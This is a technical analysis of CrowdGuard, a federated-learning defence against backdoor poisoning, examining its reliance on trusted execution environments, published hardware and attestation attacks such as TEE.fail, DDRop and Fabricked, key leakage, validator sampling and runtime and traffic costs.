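- Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, run every client's model on a small set of clean examples. They record how similarly each model treats each pair of examples, and remove the models whose patterns stand out. Across 30 attack configurations, the average F1 score was 97.6%.
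- FeRA, from *Defending the Edge* (2025), also uses a small dataset on the server, but looks at the outputs of a single layer just before the final classification.
- BNGuard, from *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025), needs no test data. It compares the running averages stored in the model's first normalisation layer, which rescales the outputs of the layer before it. On average, it accepted 99.2% of honest updates and let in 1.5% of poisoned ones. The paper's new attack got past FLAME and a variant of Krum almost every time in a cross-device setting.
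- *FedSurrogate* (2026) chooses which layers to compare afresh in each round, based on where the clients' updates differ most.

These detectors look for the backdoor in different places: near the start of the network, near the end, or wherever the updates currently disagree. This somewhat supports CrowdGuard's decision to check every layer, since a method tuned to one layer may miss an attack that changes another. Most of the detectors' high scores come from their developers' own tests, against attacks the developers chose, as CrowdGuard's did before Neves tested it. Because these detectors analyse individual updates on the server, a federation would have to run them in a server-side enclave or let the server's operator see every update.

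## Who and what has to be trusted?

A validating client's enclave is meant to stop the client from reading the updates it tests. This protection depends on a chip maker, several layers of software and the physical safety of the machine. Rieger and colleagues assume that every TEE in the federation can be trusted, and they exclude attacks that extract its built-in keys. They also exclude side channels, which leak data through indirect signs such as timing, because other researchers have developed countermeasures.

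The assumption is harder to justify here than in cloud computing, because the party that the enclave must keep out owns the machine.

### What the secrecy of an update depends on

| What the server relies on | Who could break it |
|---|---|
| The attestation key and its certificate | The chip maker, a thief who steals its signing keys, or a government that can compel it |
| Firmware without known flaws | A client that puts off security patches |
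| The check of the attestation report | Whoever runs the check |
| The test program | Its developers, or reviewers who miss a flaw |
| The libraries inside the enclave | Their maintainers, or someone who tampers with a release |
| The link between the report and the encrypted channel | Someone who controls the network |
| The physical security of the machine | The validating client |

The first party that has to be trusted is the chip maker, because every report depends on its certificates. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the processor derives it. A dishonest maker could certify a key held by an ordinary program, and that program's reports would look valid to the server.

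CrowdGuard works with any make of TEE, so a federation has to trust every maker it accepts. Suppose 15 of 20 hospitals use Intel machines and the other five use AMD. Every hospital receives all the others' updates, so a flaw in AMD's TEE alone could expose the updates of all 20.

Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April 2026 that let a malicious host read and alter the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports, using software alone. Makers can fix some such flaws by patching the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. But the validating client decides when to install the patch, and a client that wants to read the model updates has a reason to wait. The server can refuse reports from unpatched machines. According to Sakurai, attestation keys change with every firmware patch, which should make it hard for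 an unpatched machine to pass as a patched one. Refusing all unpatched machines would also shut out honest hospitals that are slow to patch.

The server can check the reports itself or leave this to a service such as Microsoft's. In June 2026, DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, announced a service that independently verifies systems in Google's cloud, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026). An outside service reduces reliance on the cloud provider but adds another company that must be trusted.

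In CrowdGuard, the check of each hospital's enclave also has to run inside the server's enclave. If the operator ran the check outside, it could collude with one hospital and approve a fake enclave there. The other hospitals wouldn't know, because they attest only the server.

Reviewers of the test program have to consider hostile input, because a malicious client's model runs in the other clients' enclaves. PyTorch, the machine-learning library that CrowdGuard uses, has traditionally saved models in a format that can run code when a program opens the file. A test program that opened updates without safeguards could let an attacker run code inside an enclave that holds decrypted models.

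Expert reviewers can miss serious flaws. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a talk on attestation protocols, Sardar says that the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed a Meta system extensively but missed an attack that his group later found.

Rieger and colleagues ran their Python code in SGX through the Gramine library, so Gramine, the Python interpreter and PyTorch all have access to the decrypted updates. Putting a whole Python system inside SGX's protected area removes much of the benefit of keeping that area small. A flaw in any of these components could leak the updates even though the hash matched, because the flaw was already there when the federation approved the program. Each fix changes the hash, so the federation has to approve the program again.

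### The client owns the machine

When a company rents a cloud server, the TEE protects the company from the server's operator. The company never touches the hardware, but the operator could open the case. The operator has guards and many employees who might notice, and its business depends on customers' trust.

In CrowdGuard, the validating client owns the machine and is also a possible attacker. A hospital that wants to read other clients' updates can choose the processor, control the operating system and attach equipment to the memory. It can take as long as it likes, practise on a second machine of the same model and replace any machine it damages. The server would detect nothing unusual, because the attestation report shows which code is running but, as Sakurai points out, not where the machine is or who manages it.

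The chip makers don't claim to protect against an owner who physically attacks the hardware. In 2025, researchers read protected data from servers by attaching a device to the memory bus. AMD says in its October 2025 security bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation.

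Intel and AMD gave a similar answer in 2026 about an attack called DDRop, saying that it falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attacker needs software control of the server, brief physical access and a circuit board that costs under $200. A validating client already has both kinds of access to its own machine, so it would only need to buy the board.

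TEE makers reasonably exclude physical attacks, since they sell these products largely to cloud companies with well-guarded data centres. But Rieger and colleagues also exclude attacks on the TEE itself, even though they assume that a malicious client may try to analyse the models it receives. Neither the makers nor Rieger and colleagues, then, claim to protect an update from a validating client that physically opens its own server.

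The exclusion may also keep hospitals from learning about the problem. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, lists two physical attacks, wiretap.fail and TEE.fail, that have no CVE. A CVE is the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. A hospital that checked its servers against the CVE list wouldn't find either attack.

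An older TEE, SGX on consumer processors, resisted this kind of attack by varying its memory encryption with every write. Sakurai notes that it has been discontinued, partly for performance reasons. The server version of SGX, which Rieger and colleagues used in their experiments, doesn't vary its encryption this way.

Sending every update to every client multiplies the risk. Suppose each hospital has an independent 2% chance of employing someone who is both able and willing to break into its enclave. A company that rents one cloud server with the same risk has a 2% chance of exposure. A hospital whose updates go to 19 others has a chance of:

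1 − 0.98^19 ≈ 32%

The 2% is invented, and real risks would not be independent if the hospitals used the same hardware. But the comparison shows why protection that satisfies a cloud customer may not be enough for a federation.

### Connections that reach the wrong machine

Even if every hospital guards its machine, the server must verify that it is sending the updates to those machines. Websites secure their connections with TLS, a protocol in which the site presents a certificate that confirms its name. Attested TLS adds attestation to TLS.

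*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard, in which an attestation report replaces the certificate. The connecting party learns which software is running at the other end but not whose machine it is running on. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE.

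In CrowdGuard, the server's enclave would be the connecting party, and all 20 hospitals run the same test program. Rieger and colleagues require both attestation and encryption, but do not specify how to link the two in their description of the architecture. Whether diversion would work therefore depends on the software that a federation chooses and on whether the server also checks each hospital's identity.

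If diversion did work, the server's operator, who controls the network, could send updates meant for honest hospitals to its own enclaves. The updates would stay secret if those enclaves were intact, but the votes would come from data the operator had chosen. If nine of the 20 clients were already malicious, diverting the connections of two honest ones would give the attackers 11 votes, a majority. An honest hospital might notice that it had stopped receiving models to test.

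The updates themselves are at risk if the attacker has a broken enclave. Sardar and colleagues warn that a single compromised TEE anywhere in the world could undermine all attested TLS connections. A malicious hospital would gain little from diverting connections, since it already receives the other 19 updates. But the operator, or an outsider with access to the network, could read every update by diverting connections to one broken machine of its own, even if all 20 hospitals kept their servers locked up.

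News coverage in July 2026, including SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), treated diversion and relay attacks as one finding, but they are separate. In a relay attack, the attacker presents a genuine report from one machine but receives the data on another. In their draft, Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a tool that checks protocols mathematically, to analyse seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

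Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, attributes the flaw to the enclave producing its report during the handshake, the opening exchange of a connection, before the key that will encrypt the data exists. The report therefore can't be tied to that key.

How serious this is depends on how easily an attacker can obtain an enclave's keys. OpenCVE's vulnerability record *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) describes an attack that uses temporary connection keys extracted from the TEE. Sakurai argues that, software flaws aside, only a physical attack could leak such a key. Sardar and colleagues point out that a key can also be predictable. Some AMD processors could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, although this doesn't establish that any attested connection was compromised. For CrowdGuard, physical attacks matter more because the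 validating client has physical possession of the machine. A client that extracted the right key could receive updates in an ordinary program while the server received a genuine attestation report.

To prevent relay attacks, Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the encryption key exists. The software maker Privasys made this change in September 2026.

To prevent diversion, the server must check whose machine it has reached. In Sakurai's scheme, each organisation signs a certificate for the unique number of its processor, and the server compares this number with the one the chip maker has vouched for. The comparison added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel TEEs. A federation of 20 hospitals could easily keep track of 20 processors.

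Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, recommends attesting each enclave first and then giving it a secret it needs to connect. He argues that a connection diverted to an impostor would fail because the impostor wouldn't have the secret. But an impostor that ran the same software in a genuine TEE could pass attestation and receive the secret, unless someone checked who owned the machine.

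Checking ownership would confirm that the server had reached hospital 7, but the hospital would still have physical custody of the machine and could open it. Sakurai's scheme relies on the organisation to keep attackers away from its hardware, so it can't protect updates from the organisation itself.

### Contracts and locked server rooms

Defenders of the design can reply that the hospitals in a federation know one another. Rieger and colleagues give the Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative as a real example of the cross-silo federations they have in mind. The members of such a federation can sign contracts, so a hospital caught opening its server could face a lawsuit and expulsion. Each hospital can also keep its server in a locked room, out of reach of a researcher curious about another hospital's patients. The most likely attacker is then an intruder who has broken into the hospital's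 network and can attack the server only through software. TEEs are much better at stopping software attacks than physical ones.

The reply also fits how poisoning might happen in practice. Nine of 20 hospitals are unlikely to sabotage their own shared model on purpose, but one intruder could take over nine hospitals that had the same security flaw. Those clients would be malicious even though no one had physically opened a server.

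But contracts only deter people who think they might be caught, and the attestation report wouldn't show that a hospital had attached a device to its own server. To detect that, the federation would need inspections, tamper-evident seals or employees willing to report tampering. Locked rooms keep out visitors and most staff, but the hospital's management can decide who is allowed in.

Intruders without physical access can also do harm through software, as in the Fabricked attack. In *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, Khandelwal reports two more attacks that read protected memory on AMD servers in lab tests. Both require control of the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. An intruder with full control of a hospital's server might have both. The defence therefore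 also depends on prompt patching, where a patch exists.

Federations differ in how well they meet these conditions:

| Federation | Who can open the machine | How well the reply holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with contracts, guarded servers and outside inspections | A few technical staff | Fairly well, if the hospitals themselves are honest |
| Competing banks or drug companies that run their own servers | A competitor | Poorly, because the owner could profit from the updates |
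| Institutions that rent enclaves from a cloud provider | The provider's staff | Well, if the members trust the provider |
| Phones, or any federation that strangers can join | The user | Not at all |

Renting from a cloud provider is closest to the setting chip makers designed their TEEs for. The hospital would no longer have physical access to the machine, and the server could check that the test was running in the provider's data centre. Sakurai describes an AMD feature that makes this check possible by giving each registered cloud provider its own kind of attestation key. Intel has a comparable system, in which a machine's owner signs a certificate for it.

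But every hospital would then have to load its patients' records into an enclave on someone else's premises, which some joined a federation to avoid. If all 20 hospitals chose the same provider, that company would have physical access to every machine holding the updates and the patient records used to test them.

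## What happens if the TEE is broken?

A client that breaks its own enclave or forges an attestation report can read every update the server sends it. In CrowdGuard, the server sends each client the updates of all the other clients in the round. Poisoning detection would probably continue as normal, so nobody would have an obvious reason to suspect a breach.

Rieger and colleagues defend their trust in TEEs partly by arguing that known side channels leak less than 100 bytes per second, which is negligible compared with the size of a model. The comparison holds for whole models, but not for keys, which are far smaller.

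### A model takes hours to leak, but a key takes less than a second

Take an image classifier with 2.7 million weights of four bytes each, or 10.8 MB in total. At the highest rate that Rieger and colleagues mention, copying it would take:

10,800,000 / 100 = 108,000 seconds = 30 hours

Even the 3.67 MB model that Zhao and colleagues used to estimate traffic would take ten hours to leak. CrowdGuard's test of all the models takes about half a minute, long enough to leak about 3,000 bytes, or 0.03% of the larger model. The client controls the operating system, which decides when the enclave runs, so it could gain some time, but the server would notice a vote that arrived a day late.

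An encryption key is typically 32 bytes long, so at the same rate it would take:

32 / 100 = 0.32 seconds

The damage depends on which key the attacker steals:

- A session key decrypts everything the server sends over one connection. If the server sends 19 models of 10.8 MB each, those 32 bytes open 205 MB.
- A sealing key decrypts any models that the enclave has stored on the client's disk.
- An attestation key lets an ordinary program pass as an enclave, so that the server willingly agrees on session keys with it.

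Rieger and colleagues write that an attacker could use a stolen key to fake a TEE, which would break the TEE completely, or to eavesdrop on models in transit. They leave such attacks out of scope, pointing to defences such as encryption code whose timing doesn't depend on the key. Their bandwidth figure therefore covers only the slowest way to steal an update.

An attacker might not need the whole model if the side channel lets them choose what to read. For example, training mostly on car images usually raises the bias of the "car" output compared with the others. A ten-class model has ten output biases, which take up 40 bytes, so an attacker could get a good idea of each hospital's most common diagnosis in under half a second.

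Checking whether a known patient's record was in the training data would take longer. In the idealised case from earlier, where 2,560 training examples pull the model in unrelated directions, the similarity between one example's pull and the whole update is about 0.02. With a random sample of 23,000 weights, chance typically produces a similarity of about 0.007, so the patient's record would stand out. Those weights take up 92 kB, which would leak in 15 minutes. Real gradients don't match this idealised case, but the attacker would still need only a small part of the model.

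### Attacks since CrowdGuard

Researchers have since stolen the kinds of key that Rieger and colleagues excluded. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues took a certification key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With this key they could sign a false report for any program on any machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up.

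Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD server. The virtual machine ran constant-time encryption code, which Rieger and colleagues cite as a defence. Such code protects against attackers who measure timing, but Chuang and colleagues had physical access to the memory.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, list $159 worth of parts for their device, not counting labour. After one short visit to install it, they did the rest of the attack in software. On Intel TDX, they got their own virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one, which a curious validating client would want to do. TDX's stronger protection mode doesn't prevent this forgery, but it protects other machines' data better. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers read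 another virtual machine's memory only in TDX's default mode.

Other attacks need no physical access. *FABRICKED* (2026), by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, presents the report-forging attack mentioned earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. *Mior* (2026), from ETH Zurich, describes a newer attack that also forges reports. Khandelwal writes that it exploits a separate flaw that remains after the fix for Fabricked. Mior needs a device such as a graphics card, which servers that train models usually have.

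Two further attacks on AMD processors can also expose keys. StackWarp can recover a private key from a single faulty signature, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). In *SKYFALL*, researchers extracted the internal state of protected virtual machines, and Khandelwal reports that this included a disk-encryption key. The researchers had modified the virtual machine to make the key easier to capture, but they say a real attacker could capture it without this change.

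| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Systems affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel certification key, AMD signing keys, forged Intel reports | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | None for current processors |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the host | Control of programs in a protected virtual machine, a private key | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Processor updates from July and October 2025 |
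| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the firmware and the hypervisor | Protected memory, forged reports | AMD SEV-SNP, confirmed on Zen 5 | Firmware updates for Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| DDRop, September 2026 | One brief visit, control of the firmware and the hypervisor | On TDX, protected memory and forged reports | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Outside the makers' threat models |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the firmware and the hypervisor, a suitable device | Protected memory, forged reports | AMD SEV-SNP, shown on one Zen 5 chip | Updates due to reach server makers in December 2026 |
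| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Saved register values, a disk-encryption key | AMD server processors | Updates due to reach server makers in November 2026 |

The makers' threat models largely explain the last column. AMD tells customers not to trust the host's firmware or hypervisor, so it has to fix attacks that start there. It doesn't promise protection against physical attacks. Intel has also indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, which is the source of the flaw behind TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

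Newer hardware won't necessarily help. Intel's next generation of Xeon server processors will be the last to include SGX, the TEE that Rieger and colleagues tested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. SGX will get security updates into the early 2030s. Intel wants customers to move to TDX, but TEE.fail and DDRop both forged TDX reports.

None of the six attacks targeted a federated-learning system. They all concern server or desktop processors, so they are not evidence for or against the security of Arm TrustZone, the TEE in many phones.

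### What a forged report gives a client

Suppose hospital 7 can forge attestation reports. It runs the agreed test program outside any enclave, modified to save a copy of every model. When the server requests attestation, the hospital sends a report with the correct hash and a valid signature. The server then encrypts the other 19 hospitals' models so that hospital 7's program can read them.

The program saves the models, tests them on the hospital's real data and returns honest votes. After 100 rounds, hospital 7 has 1,900 models, 100 from each of the other hospitals. It can run all the inference attacks that the enclaves were supposed to prevent, including those that compare the hospitals' models with one another over many rounds.

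The server would detect nothing wrong, because the report is valid and the votes are correct. The test runs faster outside an enclave, which might expose the hospital, but the hospital's program could wait before answering.

Chuang and colleagues describe a close parallel in Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its contracts private. All its validators share one master key, which each stores in its enclave. The researchers extracted one node's private key, used it to obtain the master key and so broke the confidentiality of the whole network. CrowdGuard doesn't need a shared master key, so a client that breaks its enclave in round 500 can't automatically decrypt the updates from earlier rounds. But every client receives all the updates, so one broken enclave can expose everyone's updates from then on.

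An attacker outside the federation could also try the diversion attack described earlier, using a key stolen from any suitable machine. SC Media lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the products that diversion attacks affect.

A federation can also revoke the stolen key and expel the hospital after a theft, but it can't recall the saved models, and patients can't change their medical histories. An attacker can keep the models until better inference attacks appear. For example, experts considered text reconstruction a limited threat in 2024, but a federation that shared models trained on doctors' notes then would have less reason to think them safe today.

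### A broken client and a broken server

If the server's operator breaks the server's enclave, it can read all 20 updates. A client that breaks its own enclave can read the 19 that aren't its own. For the secrecy of the updates, the two failures are therefore almost equally bad, but they differ in other ways:

| | One client's enclave fails | The server's enclave fails |
|---|---|---|
| Updates exposed | Those of the 19 other clients | Those of all 20 clients |
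| Votes exposed | The client's own | Everyone's |
| Clients' private data | Exposed only through the updates | Exposed through the updates and the votes |
| Control over the global model | One vote in 20, as before | Complete |
| Machines that an attacker could target | 20 | 1 |

Breaking the server's TEE would allow two attacks that breaking a client's TEE would not. The server's operator could ignore the clients' votes and put any poisoned update into the global model. The operator could also send out fake models and use the clients' votes to learn about their data.

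A broken server is therefore the worse failure, but a broken client is probably more likely because there are 20 of them. The federation can also guard one server more closely than 20 clients. For example, it might place the server with a cloud provider that no hospital controls, while the clients' machines stay in the hospitals.

If an intruder rather than the hospital itself breaks a client enclave, the intruder can also read that hospital's test data. This may make little difference in practice, because a hospital that trains outside the enclave keeps the same records elsewhere on the machine, where an intruder with full control can already read them.

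### Why detection can continue after privacy has failed

A client that breaks its enclave gains no extra influence over the vote. Nine malicious hospitals with broken enclaves would have only nine votes out of 20, and the honest hospitals' enclaves would still run the correct test on real data.

This independence is useful, but it also makes a breach harder to notice. If one member were copying everyone's updates, the server would still reject poisoned updates and the global model would stay accurate. A federation that judged its security only by how well it caught poisoning would not detect the copying.

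Stolen updates could still weaken detection indirectly. Rieger and colleagues tested an attacker that imitated an honest model's layer outputs, but it had to train that model on its own data. An attacker with stolen updates could imitate the other hospitals' real models instead. It would have to use models from earlier rounds, since the server sends out the current ones only after collecting everyone's updates. But a well-trained model changes little between rounds, so older models could still be a good guide. Rieger and colleagues didn't test this attack, so their detection rates may not hold once the enclaves have failed.

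An attacker could also use forged reports to defeat detection directly if the federation let in anyone with a valid report. With 11 honest clients and nine malicious ones, three fake clients would be enough to win the vote by 12 to 11. A group of hospitals that know one another can prevent this by checking who joins. Chuang and colleagues note that many blockchain networks instead accept any machine that passes attestation.

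### Limiting the damage

A federation can make enclaves harder to break, or reduce what an attacker gets from a broken one. Each measure has a cost.

The server can refuse to send updates to machines without the latest security patches. This should stop a client from using Fabricked on old firmware, but not TEE.fail, which worked on a fully updated Intel machine. Checking for patches also doesn't help before a patch exists. AMD received the report of Fabricked in August 2025 and published its guidance eight months later. For Mior, AMD lists new firmware dated August 2026 but doesn't plan to give server makers the full platform update until December. Hospitals then have to get it from their server maker.

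Refusing unpatched machines in the meantime can weaken the vote. If five of the 20 hospitals use AMD machines and the server excludes them, 15 remain. In the worst case, all five are honest and nine of the remaining 15 are malicious, which gives the attackers a majority. With only four malicious hospitals, the honest ones would still outnumber them 11 to four. The excluded hospitals could still submit updates without voting, so the model would still learn from their data.

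Changing session keys often limits how much an attacker can decrypt with one stolen key. A key used for 100 rounds lets the attacker decrypt 1,900 models, while a key used for one round exposes only 19. If both sides also create each session key from fresh random values and delete them afterwards, someone who later steals an attestation key can't use it to decrypt recorded traffic. This adds very little time, since attestation took about 0.1 seconds in the tests by Rieger and colleagues. But it doesn't stop a client that forges reports, because the server gives that client each new key. Replacing attestation keys helps only until the client steals the next one, which is easy if its equipment is still attached.

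Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only a list of specific processors in physically secure places. A federation could then reject a report signed with a key from a machine that isn't on the list. But the list would have to include hospital 7's own processor, so it wouldn't stop hospital 7. Moving that processor to a guarded data centre would stop it, but the hospital's patient data would have to move there too.

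Using fewer validating clients gives fewer machines the chance to leak updates. If one of the 20 hospitals has a broken enclave and the server picks five permanent validators at random, there is a 25% chance that it picks that hospital. If the server picked new validators each round, it would soon pick that hospital.

The price is weaker detection, because a majority of the chosen validators may be malicious. With five validators from 20 clients, the probability is:

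| Malicious clients out of 20 | Probability that at least three of the five validators are malicious |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3% |
| 9 | 40% |

Rieger and colleagues recognise this problem and calculate that fewer than 50 validators are enough to make it negligible in a federation of 1,000 clients, if few clients are malicious. If 400 of the 1,000 are malicious, 50 randomly chosen validators still have a malicious majority about 5% of the time. A small group also has less varied data. If each hospital treats a single disease, five validators can test the models on at most five diseases.

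The server could instead average several updates before sending them out, as Zhao and colleagues do, so that a broken enclave reveals only the averages. This would make CrowdGuard's test much less sensitive. In the earlier scoring example, an honest model moved a layer's output by about 0.20 and a poisoned one by 0.40, so the poisoned model scored +1.00. Suppose the server averages groups of four, and the four models' changes are at right angles to one another. An honest group then moves the output by 0.100, and a group with one poisoned update moves it by 0.132. The poisoned group scores only about +0.10 compared with the honest group.

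Averaging also means that the server has to reject honest updates along with poisoned ones. If 20 clients are split into random groups of four, a single malicious client makes the server lose three honest updates per round. With nine malicious clients, every group contains a poisoned update in about two rounds out of three, and in those rounds even a perfect test would leave the server with nothing to average.

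Clients can also add random noise to their updates before sending them. Unlike patches and keys, noise still protects an update after someone has stolen it, but Rieger and colleagues object that too much noise distorts the test for poisoned updates.

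## What does it cost, and which clients can run it?

Checking 20 models in an enclave takes a server about half a minute per round, which most hospitals and banks could tolerate. Network traffic becomes a problem much sooner, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of clients. Hardware is the firmest limit, because phones can't run CrowdGuard's test as it stands.

### Running time

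Rieger and colleagues timed the test for 20 models on an Intel Xeon server with small CIFAR-10 images. They ran it in an SGX enclave, on the same processor without the enclave, and with a GPU (graphics processor) outside any enclave. The table shows the average times in seconds over ten runs.

| Step | SGX enclave | Same processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 0.1 | – | – |
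| Transmitting the models | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Running the models on the client's images | 19.7 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Calculating the scores | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Pruning | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 29.5 | 18.1 | 12.8 |

Running the test in the enclave adds 11.4 seconds, making it take 1.6 times as long. SGX also can't use a GPU, which adds another 5.3 seconds. Most of the extra time is spent running the models. Calculating the scores takes about the same time with or without the enclave or a GPU, because the CPU always does it.

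In their discussion, Rieger and colleagues give the total as 25.5 seconds. That is 29.5 seconds minus the 4.0 seconds for transmitting the models, so they may have left that step out. Transmission could take longer in practice, because they ran the experiments on a single server. Over a 100 Mbit/s line, a client would need about 16 seconds to download 19 models of 10.8 MB each.

Some of the enclave's cost probably comes from the Gramine library. Casella compares training times on TDX servers with earlier results from SGX servers. In both cases, three clients trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds:

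| Servers | Protection | Minutes | Relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | None | 121 | 1.00 |
| SGX | Gramine without the enclave | 213 | 1.76 |
| SGX | Gramine and the enclave | 216 | 1.79 |
| SGX | Gramine, the enclave and encrypted connections | 233 | 1.93 |
| TDX | None | 70 | 1.00 |
| TDX | Protected virtual machine | 78 | 1.11 |
| TDX | Protected virtual machine and encrypted connections | 86 | 1.23 |

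Gramine caused nearly all of the slowdown before encrypted connections were added. With MobileNetV3-Small, a smaller network, it caused only about a third. Rieger and colleagues didn't time Gramine without the enclave, so nobody knows how much of CrowdGuard's slowdown comes from SGX itself.

TDX doesn't need Gramine, and its worst slowdown in Casella's tests was about 1.5 times. With the 1.23-times slowdown in the table, CrowdGuard's test would take about 22 seconds, but using TDX would require the other clients to trust more software.

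Rieger and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because training takes much longer, but they don't say how long. In Casella's TDX test, a round with one pass through the data took about 47 seconds without encrypted connections. Another half minute would lengthen that round considerably, although it would matter less for clients that train on large scans or make many passes.

The delay also grows with the number of models. If the time per model stays the same, a client in a federation of 100 would need about two and a half minutes per round. The clients work in parallel, but the server has to wait for the slowest one or leave out its vote.

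### Network traffic

In an ordinary round, each client downloads the global model and uploads its own, so 20 clients make 40 transfers. CrowdGuard also sends each of the 20 clients the other 19 models. With n clients, the number of extra transfers is:

n × (n − 1)

This gives 380 extra transfers for 20 clients and 9,900 for 100. The table shows the traffic for the 10.8 MB image classifier from the earlier example and for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by 2026 standards. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of Llama-3.1-8B as 16.07 GB.

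| Model | Clients | Extra traffic per round | Time to send it at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 10.8 MB | 20 | 4.1 GB | 3 seconds |
| Image classifier, 10.8 MB | 100 | 107 GB | 86 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16.07 GB | 20 | 6.1 TB | 81 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16.07 GB | 100 | 159 TB | 35 hours |

A small federation can therefore test image classifiers with little extra traffic, but sending out whole language models every round would be impractical for most institutions. Clients could instead keep the large model fixed and train a small add-on. With a 20 MB add-on, the extra traffic for 20 clients would be 7.6 GB.

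### Memory

To compare two models, the enclave has to hold the layer outputs of the global model and of the model under test. Rieger and colleagues put this at 94,218 numbers per image. At four bytes per number, a client with 2,560 images needs:

94,218 × 2,560 × 4 bytes ≈ 965 MB

This amount doesn't grow with the number of clients, because after testing each model, the enclave keeps only that model's distances from the global model and discards the layer outputs. For 20 models, six layers and two kinds of distance, the distances take up about 2.5 MB. Keeping the layer outputs of all 20 models and the global model would take about 10 GB.

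The server in the experiments had 128 GB of protected memory, so 965 MB fit easily. But a 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and the layer outputs of a similar network would grow by about the same factor, to about 47 GB.

An enclave with less memory could load all the models and process the images in batches, because each distance depends on only one image. Twenty models of 10.8 MB each take up 216 MB, and the outputs for 64 CIFAR-10 images about 24 MB. The client could also test the models on fewer images, as Rieger and colleagues suggest. Using a tenth of them might shorten the test to about 7 seconds, but it would leave very few examples of rare classes.

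### Using fewer validating clients

In a federation of 1,000 clients, having every client test every other client's model would take 999,000 transfers. With 50 validating clients, the number would fall to 49,950. For the 10.8 MB classifier, traffic would drop from 10.8 TB to 539 GB.

Each of the 50 clients would still have to test 999 models, which would take about 25 minutes at the speed measured in SGX. The server can't easily divide the models among the clients. CrowdGuard compares the models with one another and then compares whole ballots, so the validating clients need to test the same models.

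The price is a higher risk of a malicious majority. If M of the 1,000 clients are malicious and the server picks 50 at random, the probability follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement:

P = sum over k from 26 to 50 of C(M, k) × C(1,000 − M, 50 − k) / C(1,000, 50)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. The last column below shows the chance of at least one malicious majority in 1,000 rounds if the server picks a new group each time.

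| Malicious clients | Chance in one round | Chance in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00002% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 50% |
| 45% | 19% | Almost 100% |

Rieger and colleagues call the risk negligible when few clients are malicious, and the first row supports this. But when 30% are malicious, a risk that looks negligible in one round has an even chance of occurring at least once over a long training run, and once can be enough to plant a backdoor.

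The table also leaves out ties. When 45% of clients are malicious, exactly half of the group is malicious in another 9% of draws, so the honest clients have no majority in those draws either.

Keeping the same 50 validating clients throughout would avoid repeated draws. If 30% of clients are malicious, the chance of a malicious majority would stay at 0.07% for the whole run, but an attacker would know which 50 machines to break into.

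### What GPU enclaves cost

Rieger and colleagues suggest speeding up the test with a GPU that has its own TEE. Nobody appears to have tried this with CrowdGuard, but several studies have measured how much Nvidia's confidential mode slows down language models.

Measured slowdowns from confidential GPU inference vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it reduced throughput on an H100 by 4–8%, and by less with larger batches and inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the newer H200. But Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that average response times for two language models rose by 21% and 27%, and throughput fell by 15% and 17.5%. They give the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower throughput measured in confidential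 mode.

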